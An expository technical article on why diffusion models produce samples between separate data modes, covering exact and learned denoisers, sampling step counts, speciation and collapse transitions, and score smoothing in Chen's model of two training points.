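# Why diffusion models generate samples between separate modes, and when those samples fall outside the training classes

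## How a diffusion model generates, and what modes, classes and support are

A diffusion model is a generative model, a neural network that learns from a collection of images, sounds or videos and then produces new ones. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. Sometimes the result contains something that no training example contains. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on small black-and-white pictures that each held at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated pictures had two of the same shape. They also trained a model on photographs of hands, and some of the generated hands had six to eight fingers.

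To explain such pictures, we need to define some terms, because "outside the data" and "between two kinds of data" can each mean several things. We also need to describe how the model turns noise into a picture.

### From data to noise and back

Adding noise requires no learning. Take a clean data point x₀ (for a picture, the long list of its pixel values) and add to every entry an independent Gaussian random number with variance t:

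xₜ = x₀ + √t · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise.

At small t the picture looks grainy. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* that once √t is far larger than the spread of the data, the result is practically indistinguishable from pure noise. In their settings, the noise standard deviation ranges from 0.002 to 80, for data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Many models, including the one for shapes, also shrink the picture as the noise grows. Dividing by the shrinkage factor recovers the formula above, so the two versions differ only in scale.

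During training, a program adds noise of known variance to a clean picture, and the network receives the noisy picture along with t and estimates the clean one. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. The trained network is a denoiser, written D(x, t). Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the estimate with the least squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each is to have produced it. The exact denoiser is the function that returns this average. Karras and colleagues computed it for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that its output approaches the average of the whole dataset as the noise increases.

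Much of the theory uses the score instead of the denoiser. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data: at every point, an arrow in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The two carry the same information:

score(x, t) = (D(x, t) − x) / t.

Statisticians know this as Tweedie's formula, and *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) gives it for this kind of noise. Suppose first that the data consisted of a single clean point y. Its noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around y, and the score at x, which is the gradient of the log density, is (y − x)/t. With many clean points, the densities of their clouds add up, and the score is a weighted average of the separate clouds' scores. Each point's weight is the share of the density at x that comes from its cloud, which is also the probability that x is a noisy copy of that point. The score is therefore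 the weighted average of the clean points, minus x, divided by t, and that weighted average is the exact denoiser's output.

For example, suppose the data are one-dimensional and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has variance 3. The noisy data then have variance 4, so the score at x = 2 is −2/4, or −0.5. The exact denoiser multiplies its input by 1/4 and returns 0.5, and (0.5 − 2)/3 is −0.5, which equals the score. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the same relation as a single step, in which moving the noisy point along the score with step size t gives the denoised estimate. Networks that predict the added noise, such as the shapes model, express the same thing on another scale.

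*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed two problems with learning the score of the clean data and following it uphill. The data came from two well-separated Gaussian clusters, one with a fifth of the samples and the other with the rest. A network estimated the score reliably only near the two centres, because there were hardly any samples elsewhere. Even with the exact score, a sampler that followed it uphill with small random perturbations put the wrong share of points in each cluster, because the score inside one cluster barely depends on how much data the other holds. Adding heavy noise to the data fills the empty region between the clusters, and lowering the noise in stages during sampling recovered the right shares.

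Generation therefore begins with a draw of pure noise at the largest t. The sampler applies the denoiser, moves the point part of the way to the denoiser's output, and repeats this at a lower noise level until no noise remains. In the simplest deterministic version, which follows from the equation that Karras and colleagues use, lowering the noise standard deviation from σ to σ′ replaces x with

x′ = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x, σ²).

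Halving the standard deviation of the noise, for example, moves the point halfway to the current estimate. The estimate changes after every move, so one step is not enough. The shapes model used 1,000 noise levels, and Karras and colleagues needed 35 network evaluations to generate a CIFAR-10 image.

A deterministic sampler, such as the probability-flow method in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), uses random numbers only for the starting noise. A stochastic sampler also adds noise during sampling. With the exact score and infinitely small steps, both produce the same distribution of points at every noise level, though the individual paths differ.

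### Modes, classes and support

In this literature, a mode is a region where the data distribution is concentrated, separated from other such regions by areas of little or no probability. Elsewhere in statistics, the word often means only the peak. A class is a set of examples that share a label or a rule, and it may contain several modes. For example, the valid shape pictures form a single class under the rule that no shape appears twice. They fall into at least eight modes because each of the three shapes is either present or absent, and no picture contains part of a shape.

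The papers use these terms more loosely. Aithal and colleagues mention in passing that a mode can be a class. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) counts every valid configuration as a "semantic class", so its dataset of chess positions has at least 10⁴⁴ classes.

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all of the probability. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as the intersection of all closed sets that have probability 1. A point belongs to the support if every ball around it, however small, has some chance of containing data. For data spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, the support is those two intervals with their end points, so a sample at 1.5 is outside it.

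The strict definition is not useful for Gaussian mixtures, which researchers often use as test data because they can write down the true score. One of the mixtures in Aithal and colleagues' experiments has three equally weighted Gaussians centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Gaussian density is never zero, so the support of this mixture is the entire line, and no sample could count as wrong under the strict definition. The support includes 1.5, for example, although the density there is about 10⁻²¹, compared with 2.7 at each peak.

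The remedy is a threshold. Choose a tiny number ε, write q for the data density, and define the hallucination set as

H_ε = { x : q(x) ≤ ε }.

The effective support is everything outside H_ε, and a hallucination is any generated sample inside H_ε. Aithal and colleagues wrote the condition for H_ε as q(x) < ε and allowed ε to be zero, but the set would then be empty because a density is never negative. The version with ≤ comes from Bhosale and colleagues.

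For one-dimensional mixtures, both groups apply a six-sigma rule: a sample is a hallucination if it lies more than six standard deviations from every mean. About two in a billion points from the true mixture lie that far from every mean, so 100 million true draws would contain 0.2 on average. Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million samples from their trained models, so chance does not explain any sizeable number of hallucinations among them. For their mixture, the rule corresponds to an ε of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The precise value of ε hardly matters because the density falls so steeply. Going from six standard deviations to seven lowers ε more than 600-fold but moves the boundary by only 0.05.

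It matters more when modes are wide or close together. Bhosale and colleagues placed three Gaussians at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The bands extending six standard deviations either side of neighbouring means are therefore only 0.08 apart. With a standard deviation ten times as large, the three curves would merge into a single hump, leaving no region between modes.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues review the evidence that natural images lie on a surface of far lower dimension than the space of all possible pixel values. Such a surface has no volume, so the distribution has no ordinary density to compare with ε. Bhosale and colleagues use an "effective" density in this case. In their experiments, they judge whether a sample falls outside the "effective support" using programmed rules for shapes, playing cards and chess positions, a classifier for handwritten digits, and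 human annotators for hands. The answer also depends on whether q describes the training examples, a class or the true distribution.

Bhosale and colleagues call a sample inside the effective support memorized if it lies within a small distance δ of some training example, and generalized if it does not. Every output is hallucinated, memorized or generalized, so a method that lowers the share of hallucinations must raise at least one of the other shares. They also measure memorization because a method could look successful simply because the model had started to copy its training data.

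*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that many papers on diffusion models use "hallucination" to mean a mismatch between the image and the text prompt. A picture of a dog generated from a prompt for a cat is a hallucination in that sense, but it may not be one in the sense used here, because it may be an ordinary picture of a dog.

### Three senses of "between"

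Suppose the data consist of only two points in the plane, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The point (0.5, 0.5) is a blend of the two. The point (1, 1) is a new combination of their coordinates, with the first from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), and it does not lie on the line that joins them.

Aithal and colleagues define mode interpolation as generating a blend, θx + (1 − θ)y for some θ between 0 and 1, where x and y are in the effective support and the blend is in the hallucination set. For pictures, the blend is a weighted average of their pixel values, and it looks like a double exposure. For example, averaging a picture that has a square near the top with one that has a square near the bottom produces a picture with two half-strength squares.

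The shapes model's faulty pictures, however, contain two full squares, not two faint ones, so Aithal and colleagues say that the interpolation there happens in representation space, meaning among the lists of numbers the network uses to encode pictures internally. In a two-dimensional map of these encodings, the pictures with two squares sat between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This fits the idea, but it is weaker evidence than the concrete confirmation they take it to be, because the mapping technique they used (t-SNE) distorts distances.

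A midpoint in a learned representation can be a good picture. For example, the midpoint between the encodings of a face turned left and a face turned right may be a face looking straight ahead, whereas averaging the pixels would smear the two together. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* notes that some interpolations are wanted, and cites work that steers a model towards blends of attributes missing from its training data. For video, *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies the ε definition directly to latent codes, the compressed descriptions from which a decoder rebuilds the frames, so "between" there means between codes.

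The point (1, 1) represents recombination, in which parts that each occur in the data form a whole that the data exclude. Examples are a picture with two squares, and a hand with six fingers if each finger looks normal on its own. This description does not involve a midpoint. The same faulty picture can be both a midpoint in a representation and an excluded combination of valid parts, and looking at the picture alone will not show which description better explains how it arose.

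### Mode collapse

Mode interpolation, which produces samples where there should be none, differs from mode collapse, an older and better-known failure. *Convex Smoothed Autoencoder-Optimal Transport model* (2021) defines collapse as generating from only some of the modes, or from the modes in the wrong proportions, and contrasts it with "mode mixture", an earlier name for samples that fall off the data and between modes. Every output of a collapsed model may be flawless, so detecting collapse requires comparing the whole collection of samples with the data.

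*Mode Collapse and Regularity of Optimal Transportation Maps* (2019) illustrates both failures with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real data. On data with 25 clusters, one generator missed some of the clusters. PacGAN, a variant meant to reduce mode collapse, covered all 25 but also generated many samples between them.

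Diffusion models can collapse too, particularly after distillation, which trains a faster "student" model to imitate a slower one. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) reports distilling the image model FLUX.1-dev, sampled in 50 steps, into four-step students with different training objectives. Students trained with adversarial or distribution-matching objectives lost coverage and diversity, while a consistency-style objective, which trains the student to give matching outputs along a sampling path, preserved both. Reducing hallucinations can also cause mode collapse, as Bhosale and colleagues observed with dynamic guidance, which reduces hallucinations by choosing a class to steer towards at each denoising step.

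## What the exact denoiser does with a point that several modes could explain

When a noisy point could have come from either of two modes, the exact denoiser returns a weighted average of the two, which may belong to neither. A sampler that uses the exact denoiser and takes enough steps still ends on real data, so this averaging alone does not explain samples between modes.

### Averaging at high noise, choosing at low noise

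The simplest example has two training points on a line, at −1 and +1, and Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing*, works through it in detail. Suppose that noise of variance t has moved one of the two points to x. The density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2t) if the point started at +1, and to exp(−(x + 1)²/2t) if it started at −1. Dividing one by the other gives odds of exp(2x/t) in favour of +1, so the probability of +1 is

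w = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/t)).

The exact denoiser returns the average of the two points with these weights, w · (+1) + (1 − w) · (−1), which simplifies to

D(x, t) = tanh(x/t).

*Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference* (2024) gives the same formula for a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. Its slope here is 1/t at x = 0, so the curve is gentle at high noise and almost a jump at low noise. The values for a noisy point at x = 0.3 are as follows.

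| Noise variance t | Probability of +1 | Denoiser output | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.04 | over 99.9999% | almost exactly 1 | 25 |

At t = 1 the odds in favour of +1 are less than 2 to 1, and the denoiser's output of 0.29 is far from both training points. At t = 0.04 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the noisy point is 3.5 standard deviations from +1 and 6.5 from −1. Noise rarely moves a point 3.5 standard deviations, but it moves one 6.5 so much more rarely that the odds in favour of +1 are more than 3 million to 1.

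At high noise, the exact denoiser outputs an average because training penalizes squared error. At x = 0, the two training points are equally likely. An estimate of 0 always has a squared error of 1, while an estimate of +1 has an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages 2. A denoiser that picked a real data point would therefore score worse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that at high noise the optimal denoiser's output is almost never in a high-probability region of the data. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) calls the result a "posterior averaging artifact".

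The same calculation works for pictures. If the training set consists of two pictures, and subtracting their average from each leaves m and −m, then the exact denoiser returns m · tanh(m·x/t), where m·x is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values. The output is always a mixture of the two pictures. At high noise it looks like a double exposure, and at low noise it nearly always looks like one picture or the other.

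### Why the average is only a direction of travel

Because the sampler moves only part of the way to each estimate, its intermediate points should resemble noisy data rather than clean data. When t is at least 1, the noisy versions of −1 and +1 form a single hump peaked at 0, so a point at 0.29 is ordinary. The density splits into two humps only when t falls below 1.

If a point starts at x = 0.3 when t = 1, and each step halves the standard deviation of the noise, the first step moves the point only to 0.296. But t is now 0.25, so the probability of +1 has risen from 65% to 91%, and the denoiser's output from 0.29 to 0.83. The next step moves the point to 0.56 and lowers the probability of −1 to about one in 60 million. From then on, each step halves the remaining distance to +1.

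Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. A point closer to one training example is more likely to have come from it, so the denoiser pulls the point more strongly towards that example, which brings it closer still. In the two-point example, falling noise starts the process by making the nearer training example more likely before the noisy point has moved much.

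Near the midpoint, as the noise falls, the exact deterministic path moves towards 0 while t is above 1 and away from 0 once t is below 1. A point at exactly 0 would stay there, because tanh(0) is 0 at every noise level, but the probability of starting at exactly 0 is zero.

### Too few steps

The argument depends on taking enough steps. If the sampler starts again at x = 0.3 with t = 1 and goes straight to zero noise, the update formula reduces to the denoiser's output, so the sample is 0.29, between the modes.

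Now stop once on the way, at t = 0.04, where the noise standard deviation is 0.2. The first step gives

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.291 = 0.293,

and the second gives tanh(0.293/0.04), which differs from 1 by less than a millionth. The denoiser is exact in both cases. The extra stop hardly moved the point, but it allowed a second evaluation at a noise level where the denoiser no longer averages.

The position of the stop matters as much as the number of steps. Stopping at t = 0.64 instead gives a final sample of about 0.435. Even with the stop at t = 0.04, about 5% of noisy points at t = 1 finish more than 0.01 away from both training points because they start too close to the middle. Adding a third step, with a second stop at t = 0.0016, cuts that share to about 1 in 10,000.

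Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024) call this problem "few-step ambiguity" in *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*. At pure noise, the optimal prediction points to the average of the whole dataset, so a single step fails for any data with several modes, however well the network has learned. Coarse steps also shrink the spread inside a mode. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the exact denoiser multiplies its input by 1/4, one-step samples have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this shrinkage in image deblurring, where the desired estimate is the average of the samples. It chooses sampler settings whose step error pulls the samples towards that average.

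The effect is easy to see in video generation. In *What One Sample Cannot See*, Li and Wang (2026) ran five image-to-video models with two denoising steps and with their usual 35 or 50. In the two-step videos, moving objects were blurred and stopped moving early, and the videos looked alike from one random start to another. CogVideoX still scored higher with two steps (0.356) than with 50 (0.301) on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares a generated video with one recording of a real experiment. This is because, as with the squared error above, a blur between possible outcomes is closer on average to the recorded outcome than a sharp video of the wrong one.

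Li and Wang then drew a second sample for each scene and corrected the score for how much the samples varied. With this correction, two-step sampling scored worse for all five models, and CogVideoX fell from 0.737 to 0.607. These are trained networks, so some of the blur may come from something other than the averaging an exact denoiser does. But the comparison changed only the number of steps. In three of the models, changing the single intermediate noise level improved the corrected score without retraining, as the two-point example would suggest.

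One-step generation is still possible, but the network has to learn a different function. In the two-point example, the exact path from x = 0.3 at t = 1 ends at +1, so a one-step generator should return 1, not 0.29. Frans and colleagues train a network that also takes the step size as input. For the smallest steps, it learns the usual average direction. For larger steps, it learns to make one step match two consecutive steps of half the size. Training takes about 16% more computation than for an ordinary diffusion model.

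Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) improved this family of methods in *On the Design of One-step Diffusion via Shortcutting Flow Paths*, reaching a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.53 with a single step on 256-pixel ImageNet photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. A blurred average of the dataset would score very badly, but FID does not measure how many samples lie between modes.

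### When the sampler settles on a mode

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, calculated when the choice between −1 and +1 takes place. They used a stochastic sampler for the kind of model that shrinks the data as the noise grows. At high noise the midpoint is stable: if random noise pushes a point to one side, the sampler pulls it back. The midpoint becomes unstable when the factor that multiplies the data rises above

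√(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.644,

and two stable positions branch off from it and move towards the training points. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the equations treat both sides alike and yet each path ends up on one side.

If we divide out the shrinkage, the threshold is a noise variance of √2, or about 1.41. This is above t = 1, where the noisy density splits into two humps, because the sampler also pushes points outwards to undo the shrinking.

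According to this analysis, random noise close to the threshold decides the result, and noise from long before it has little influence. To test this in trained models, Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the early part of sampling on five image datasets, starting from Gaussian noise at later and later points of a 1,000-step schedule. FID at first stayed about the same, and sometimes improved, but beyond a certain point it worsened sharply. The flat stretch is better evidence for the theory than the worsening, some of which was inevitable because Gaussian noise resembles the noisy data less as the start moves later.

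Skipping the early phase of sampling also helps when the sampler takes few steps. On CIFAR-10, starting late lowered the FID of a five-step deterministic sampler from 44.6 to 26.4.

Choosing a mode and choosing a training example are the same event when there are only two training points, but they are separate events in larger datasets. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call the choice of a class "speciation" and the later choice of a single training example "collapse". They derived the time of each for large datasets in many dimensions, using methods from statistical physics and working, they say, to that field's standard of rigour.

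They measure time by a variable τ, with the data shrinking by a factor of e^(−τ) and the noise variance growing to 1 − e^(−2τ). In the unshrunken units used so far, the noise variance is t = e^(2τ) − 1. Suppose the data form two classes, and let Λ be the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary most, which is the direction that separates the classes. Speciation takes place at the time τ_S for which

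Λ · e^(−2τ_S) = 1, or τ_S = ½ log Λ.

For large Λ, t is therefore roughly equal to Λ. The sampler settles on a class when the noise variance has fallen to about the variance between the classes, because above that level the noise hides the difference. For the points −1 and +1, Λ is 1, and setting the two variances equal gives t = 1, where the two humps separate. Λ can be much larger for pictures, because many pixels each provide a little evidence about the class and the evidence adds up. It ranged from 3 for ImageNet pictures 16 pixels wide to 61 for the larger pictures in the LSUN dataset.

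To check the formula, Biroli and colleagues ran a stochastic sampler partway, copied the sample, and continued each copy with different random noise. If the copies ended in different classes, the class was not yet determined when the sample was copied. They did this with networks trained on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores, from five image datasets. As they copied the sample later in the process, the probability that both copies ended in the same class rose from one half to one around the predicted time. After time was rescaled by the predicted value, the curves for the five datasets looked much alike.

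Collapse depends on how much space the training examples fill. At noise variance t, each of the n examples is at the centre of a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. Collapse sets in when these clouds no longer cover the region that noisy samples from the true distribution would occupy. In terms of entropy, a logarithmic measure of volume, the boundary is where

H(t) = log n + (d/2) · log(2πe·t),

with H(t) the entropy of the noisy true distribution and the right-hand side that of n separate clouds. For a Gaussian cluster with variance s² in every direction, H(t) is (d/2) · log(2πe·(s² + t)). Solving for t gives

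t_C = s² / (n^(2/d) − 1),

which in the other time variable is τ_C = ½ log(1 + s²/(n^(2/d) − 1)), the formula that Biroli and colleagues give for a mixture of two such clusters.

The number of examples needed to postpone collapse grows exponentially with the dimension. For the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, t_C is about 141 times s². Lowering t_C to a hundredth of s² would take more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ examples. The formula overestimates the number needed for real photographs, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but no image dataset is nearly large enough to avoid collapse.

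Biroli and colleagues also observed collapse in trained networks, close to the predicted times. They had to use very small training sets (200 LSUN images or 2,000 ImageNet images) because a network trained on more data could not reproduce the exact score at low noise.

The two transitions also occur in settings other than Gaussian noise on single images. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases, under the same criteria, in models of discrete symbols. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when a model generates two coupled kinds of data together, the strength of the coupling shifts the speciation time.

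### Noising an image part of the way

Another way to find out when the class is settled is to noise a real image partway and let the model denoise it. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, did this with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and a model that receives no class label. They used an image classifier to compare each original with its regenerated version. The classifier's early layers respond to details such as edges and textures, and its final outputs represent the class.

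With a little noise, only details changed. About halfway through the noise schedule, the similarity of the final outputs dropped sharply, which means the class had changed. The early layers changed gradually, and beyond the transition they were more alike than the final outputs. Some details of the old image therefore survived in an image of a new class. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. This contradicts the earlier view that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

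A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), puts the class change somewhat later, at about 60% of the schedule. Neighbouring patches of the image tended to change together, most strongly between 60% and 70%. These percentages are positions in one model's noise schedule, so they do not translate directly into the variances in the speciation formula.

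To explain the pattern, Sclocchi and colleagues built artificial data from a random grammar, for which the exact denoiser can be computed. A class label expands into a few features, each feature expands into smaller ones, and so on down to the visible symbols. Every level permits several expansions. If the grammar permits only a small enough fraction of all combinations, errors in a symbol can be corrected from its neighbours, and the class remains recoverable up to a definite noise level. Above that level, the probability of recovering the class drops suddenly to chance, while the small features fade gradually, as they did in the photographs. A mixture of two Gaussians also has a class transition, but it has no smaller parts that could carry over from one class to another.

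The grammar example also shows that reusing parts is not an error in itself. The exact denoiser for the grammar combines old parts into new sequences that all obey the rules. It can do this because it averages over every sequence the grammar can produce, whereas a real model has only a finite set of examples.

### Why exact reversal returns only training examples

On a finite training set, the exact denoiser cannot produce anything new. The proof starts from the way noise spreads out a probability density. If p is the density of the noisy data at variance t, then

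∂p/∂t = ½ ∇²p = ∇ · (½ p ∇log p).

The right-hand expression also describes a crowd of points that move without any randomness, each at velocity

dx/dt = −½ ∇log p(x).

Both processes therefore produce the same density at every t. Running the second backwards, from high noise to low, takes the points through all the noisy densities in reverse order. This is the deterministic sampler with infinitely small steps, and ∇log p is the score, which we can compute from the exact denoiser.

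For a training set of n examples, the noisy density is the average of n Gaussians, one centered on each example. As t falls to zero, the Gaussians shrink to points, so the sampler ends on a training example, and each example is equally likely, with probability 1/n. In practice, sampling starts from a pure Gaussian, which differs slightly from the noisy data at the largest t. This can change how often each example appears, but the outputs are still training examples with probability 1.

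Kamb and Ganguli conclude that a diffusion model can produce original output only by failing to reach its training objective. Chen reaches the same conclusion for the two training points, where the exact score makes every sample −1 or +1. A model that generates anything else must have taken steps that were too large or used an inexact denoiser. For example, a trained network may learn a smoothed version of the score, or denoise each part of an image using only the patch around it.

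The effect of errors in the score also depends on when they occur. Biroli and colleagues expect that errors before speciation could produce realistic images in the wrong proportions, while errors at low noise help prevent collapse onto the training examples.

The same inexactness can be useful or harmful. A sample at 0.5 is a correct generalization if −1 and +1 are examples from a continuous range, such as two positions of an object that can also be anywhere in between, but it is a hallucination if −1 and +1 are the only valid values.

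## How a learned denoiser smooths the boundary between modes

When the training points are −1 and +1 and t = 0.04, the exact denoiser's output jumps from nearly −1 to nearly +1 as the noisy point moves from −0.1 to 0.1. Neural networks tend to learn a more gradual rise, which leaves some samples between the two points no matter how many steps the sampler takes.

### The smoothing hypothesis

Researchers had already concluded that diffusion models generate new samples because networks learn the score imperfectly, but nobody knew what form the error took. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) proposed that the error resembles smoothing, because a network in training tends to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. This tendency is called spectral bias.

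To isolate the effect of smoothing, they replaced the network with a sampler that computes the exact denoiser's output at several randomly shifted copies of the noisy point and averages the results. In the two-point example at low noise, suppose the noisy point is at 0.1 and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2. About 69% of the copies fall to the right of the midpoint and give +1, while the rest give −1, so the average is about 0.38. For a noisy point at 0.6, nearly every copy gives +1 and the average is 0.997. Smoothing therefore has little effect except near the boundary.

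Scarvelis and colleagues proved that if the sampler averages over M copies and takes enough steps, every sample ends at an average of M training examples, with repeats allowed. For training points at −1 and 1 and M = 4, the possible outputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The weights favour examples that are close together, so averages of distant examples are rare. The method also generated new images on a laptop without a graphics processor, working on compressed codes from a separate, pretrained network. Smoothing is therefore enough to produce new samples, but this does not show that trained networks smooth in the same way.

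### Why training favours a ramp

Errors between the modes add little to the training loss because noisy training points rarely land there. At t = 0.04, the midpoint is five noise standard deviations from each training point, and only about 3 in a million noisy points land within 0.1 of it. If a network replaces the jump with a straight ramp from −1 at x = −0.6 to +1 at x = 0.6, the slope at the midpoint falls from 25 to 1.67. The average squared difference from the exact denoiser is still only 0.0006, compared with a noise variance of 0.04.

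Steepness, on the other hand, is expensive for a network trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Chen uses an earlier theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer and a single input. It ties the size of the weights needed to represent a function f to the total bending of f,

R = ∫ |f″(x)| dx,

which adds up every change in slope. At t = 0.04, the exact score has a total bending of 2/t², or 1,250. For the ramp it is 83. Chen (2026), in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, an account for Google Research, describes the result as a steep drop softened into a gentler slope.

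Training time and network size matter too. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. For a network with 4 million parameters, sample quality levelled off after about 100,000 updates, whatever the number of photographs. The network began copying training photographs later, after roughly 300 updates per photograph, or 300,000 updates for a set of 1,000. If training stops between these two points, the network has learned a smooth score that barely depends on which photographs it was trained on.

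Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before copying starts grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, even when every update uses the whole dataset. The delay therefore can't be explained by the network seeing each photograph less often when the dataset is larger.

They explained the two times with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the second. The output is then linear in the trained weights, and under gradient descent the error shrinks exponentially along independent directions, each at its own rate. When the network has many more parameters than examples, the rates form two well-separated groups. The network learns the broad shape of the score along the fast directions, at rates that do not depend on the number of examples. It learns the sharp detail around individual examples along the slow directions, which become slower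 as the dataset grows. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot represent that detail, and even unlimited training does not lead to copying.

In these results, the network reaches the sharp score sooner when it has fewer training examples, because there are fewer boundaries to fit. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern when they compared the directions of the learned and exact scores at training images with faint noise (standard deviation 0.01). For a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity was 0.74, an angle of about 43 degrees. For one trained on 1,200 pictures of cats and caracals (a long-eared wild cat), it was 0.99, or about 6 degrees.

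This comparison provides little evidence about the boundaries, because an image with such faint noise is close to one training image and far from any boundary. Zhou and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the cat pictures. They took pairs of nearby points on opposite sides of the boundary between two training images and measured how far apart one sampling step moved them. At low noise, a step using the exact score moved them much further apart than a step using the learned score. A network can therefore match the exact score closely around its training images and still smooth the boundary between them.

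Adding more data to two separate modes also doesn't fill the gap between them. The share of noisy points that land in the gap at a given noise level depends on the distance between the modes and their widths, so it stays the same. A larger dataset makes the network less likely to copy training examples, but does little to make it learn a sharp boundary between modes.

### A model with an exact solution

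Chen worked out what a ramp does to the samples. The newest version of the paper, *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. For the training points −1 and +1, it replaces the score at low noise with three straight pieces:

- (−1 − x)/t, for x below −(1 − δ)
- δ/(1 − δ) · x/t, for x between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ
- (1 − x)/t, for x above 1 − δ

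The outer pieces are the exact score to a very good approximation. They pull the noisy point towards the nearer training point. The middle piece also pushes outwards, but more weakly. Because the denoiser equals x plus t times the score, its output is −1 on the left, +1 on the right and

D(x, t) = x/(1 − δ)

in the middle. This is the ramp. It is also what Scarvelis and colleagues' kind of smoothing gives if the shifts are uniform between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ and the average runs over all of them.

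The number δ is the distance from each training point at which the ramp begins. Chen sets it to

δ = κ√t,

so the ramp begins κ standard deviations of the noise away from each training point. The middle region is 2(1 − κ√t) wide and grows as the noise falls. For κ = 2, it runs from −0.6 to 0.6 at t = 0.04 and from −0.8 to 0.8 at t = 0.01, and it fills the whole gap when the noise reaches zero. A fixed κ keeps nearly the same share of noisy training points on the ramp at every low noise level. It also keeps the squared error of the denoiser roughly proportional to the noise variance.

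In Chen's model, the exact score applies at high noise, down to some variance t₀ below 1/κ², and the smoothed score takes over from there. The sampler follows the deterministic equation dx/dt = −½ · score. In the middle region, this becomes

dx/dt = −½ · δ/(1 − δ) · x/t.

A point at x when the noise variance is t will, when the variance has fallen to s, be at

x · (1 − κ√s)/(1 − κ√t).

Setting s to zero gives the final sample, x/(1 − δ), where δ is evaluated at the starting variance t. The edges of the middle region follow the same formula, so no path crosses them. A point that starts in the middle region ends strictly between the training points, and one that starts outside it ends on the nearer training point.

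For example, take a point at x = 0.3 when t = 0.04, and let κ = 2. The exact denoiser would send it to +1. With the smoothed score, it moves to 0.4 when the noise standard deviation has halved, to 0.45 when it has halved again, and finally to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The smoothed denoiser's output is 0.5 at every stage, so extra steps cannot move the sample to a mode as they could with the exact denoiser.

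### How many samples land in between

A sample ends between the training points if it is in the middle region when smoothing begins. At that moment the noisy points still follow the exact distribution, so the question is how often noise moves a training point more than κ standard deviations towards the other one. The probability is

Φ(−κ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. There is a tiny correction for points that noise carries all the way across the gap.

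| κ | Share of samples between the points | Squared error added, relative to t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.02% |

The last column is the average squared difference from the exact denoiser, divided by the noise variance, in the limit of low noise. At t = 0.04, the value for κ = 2 is higher, at 1.6%. A network can therefore match the exact denoiser very closely on average and still generate more than 2% of its samples where there are no data.

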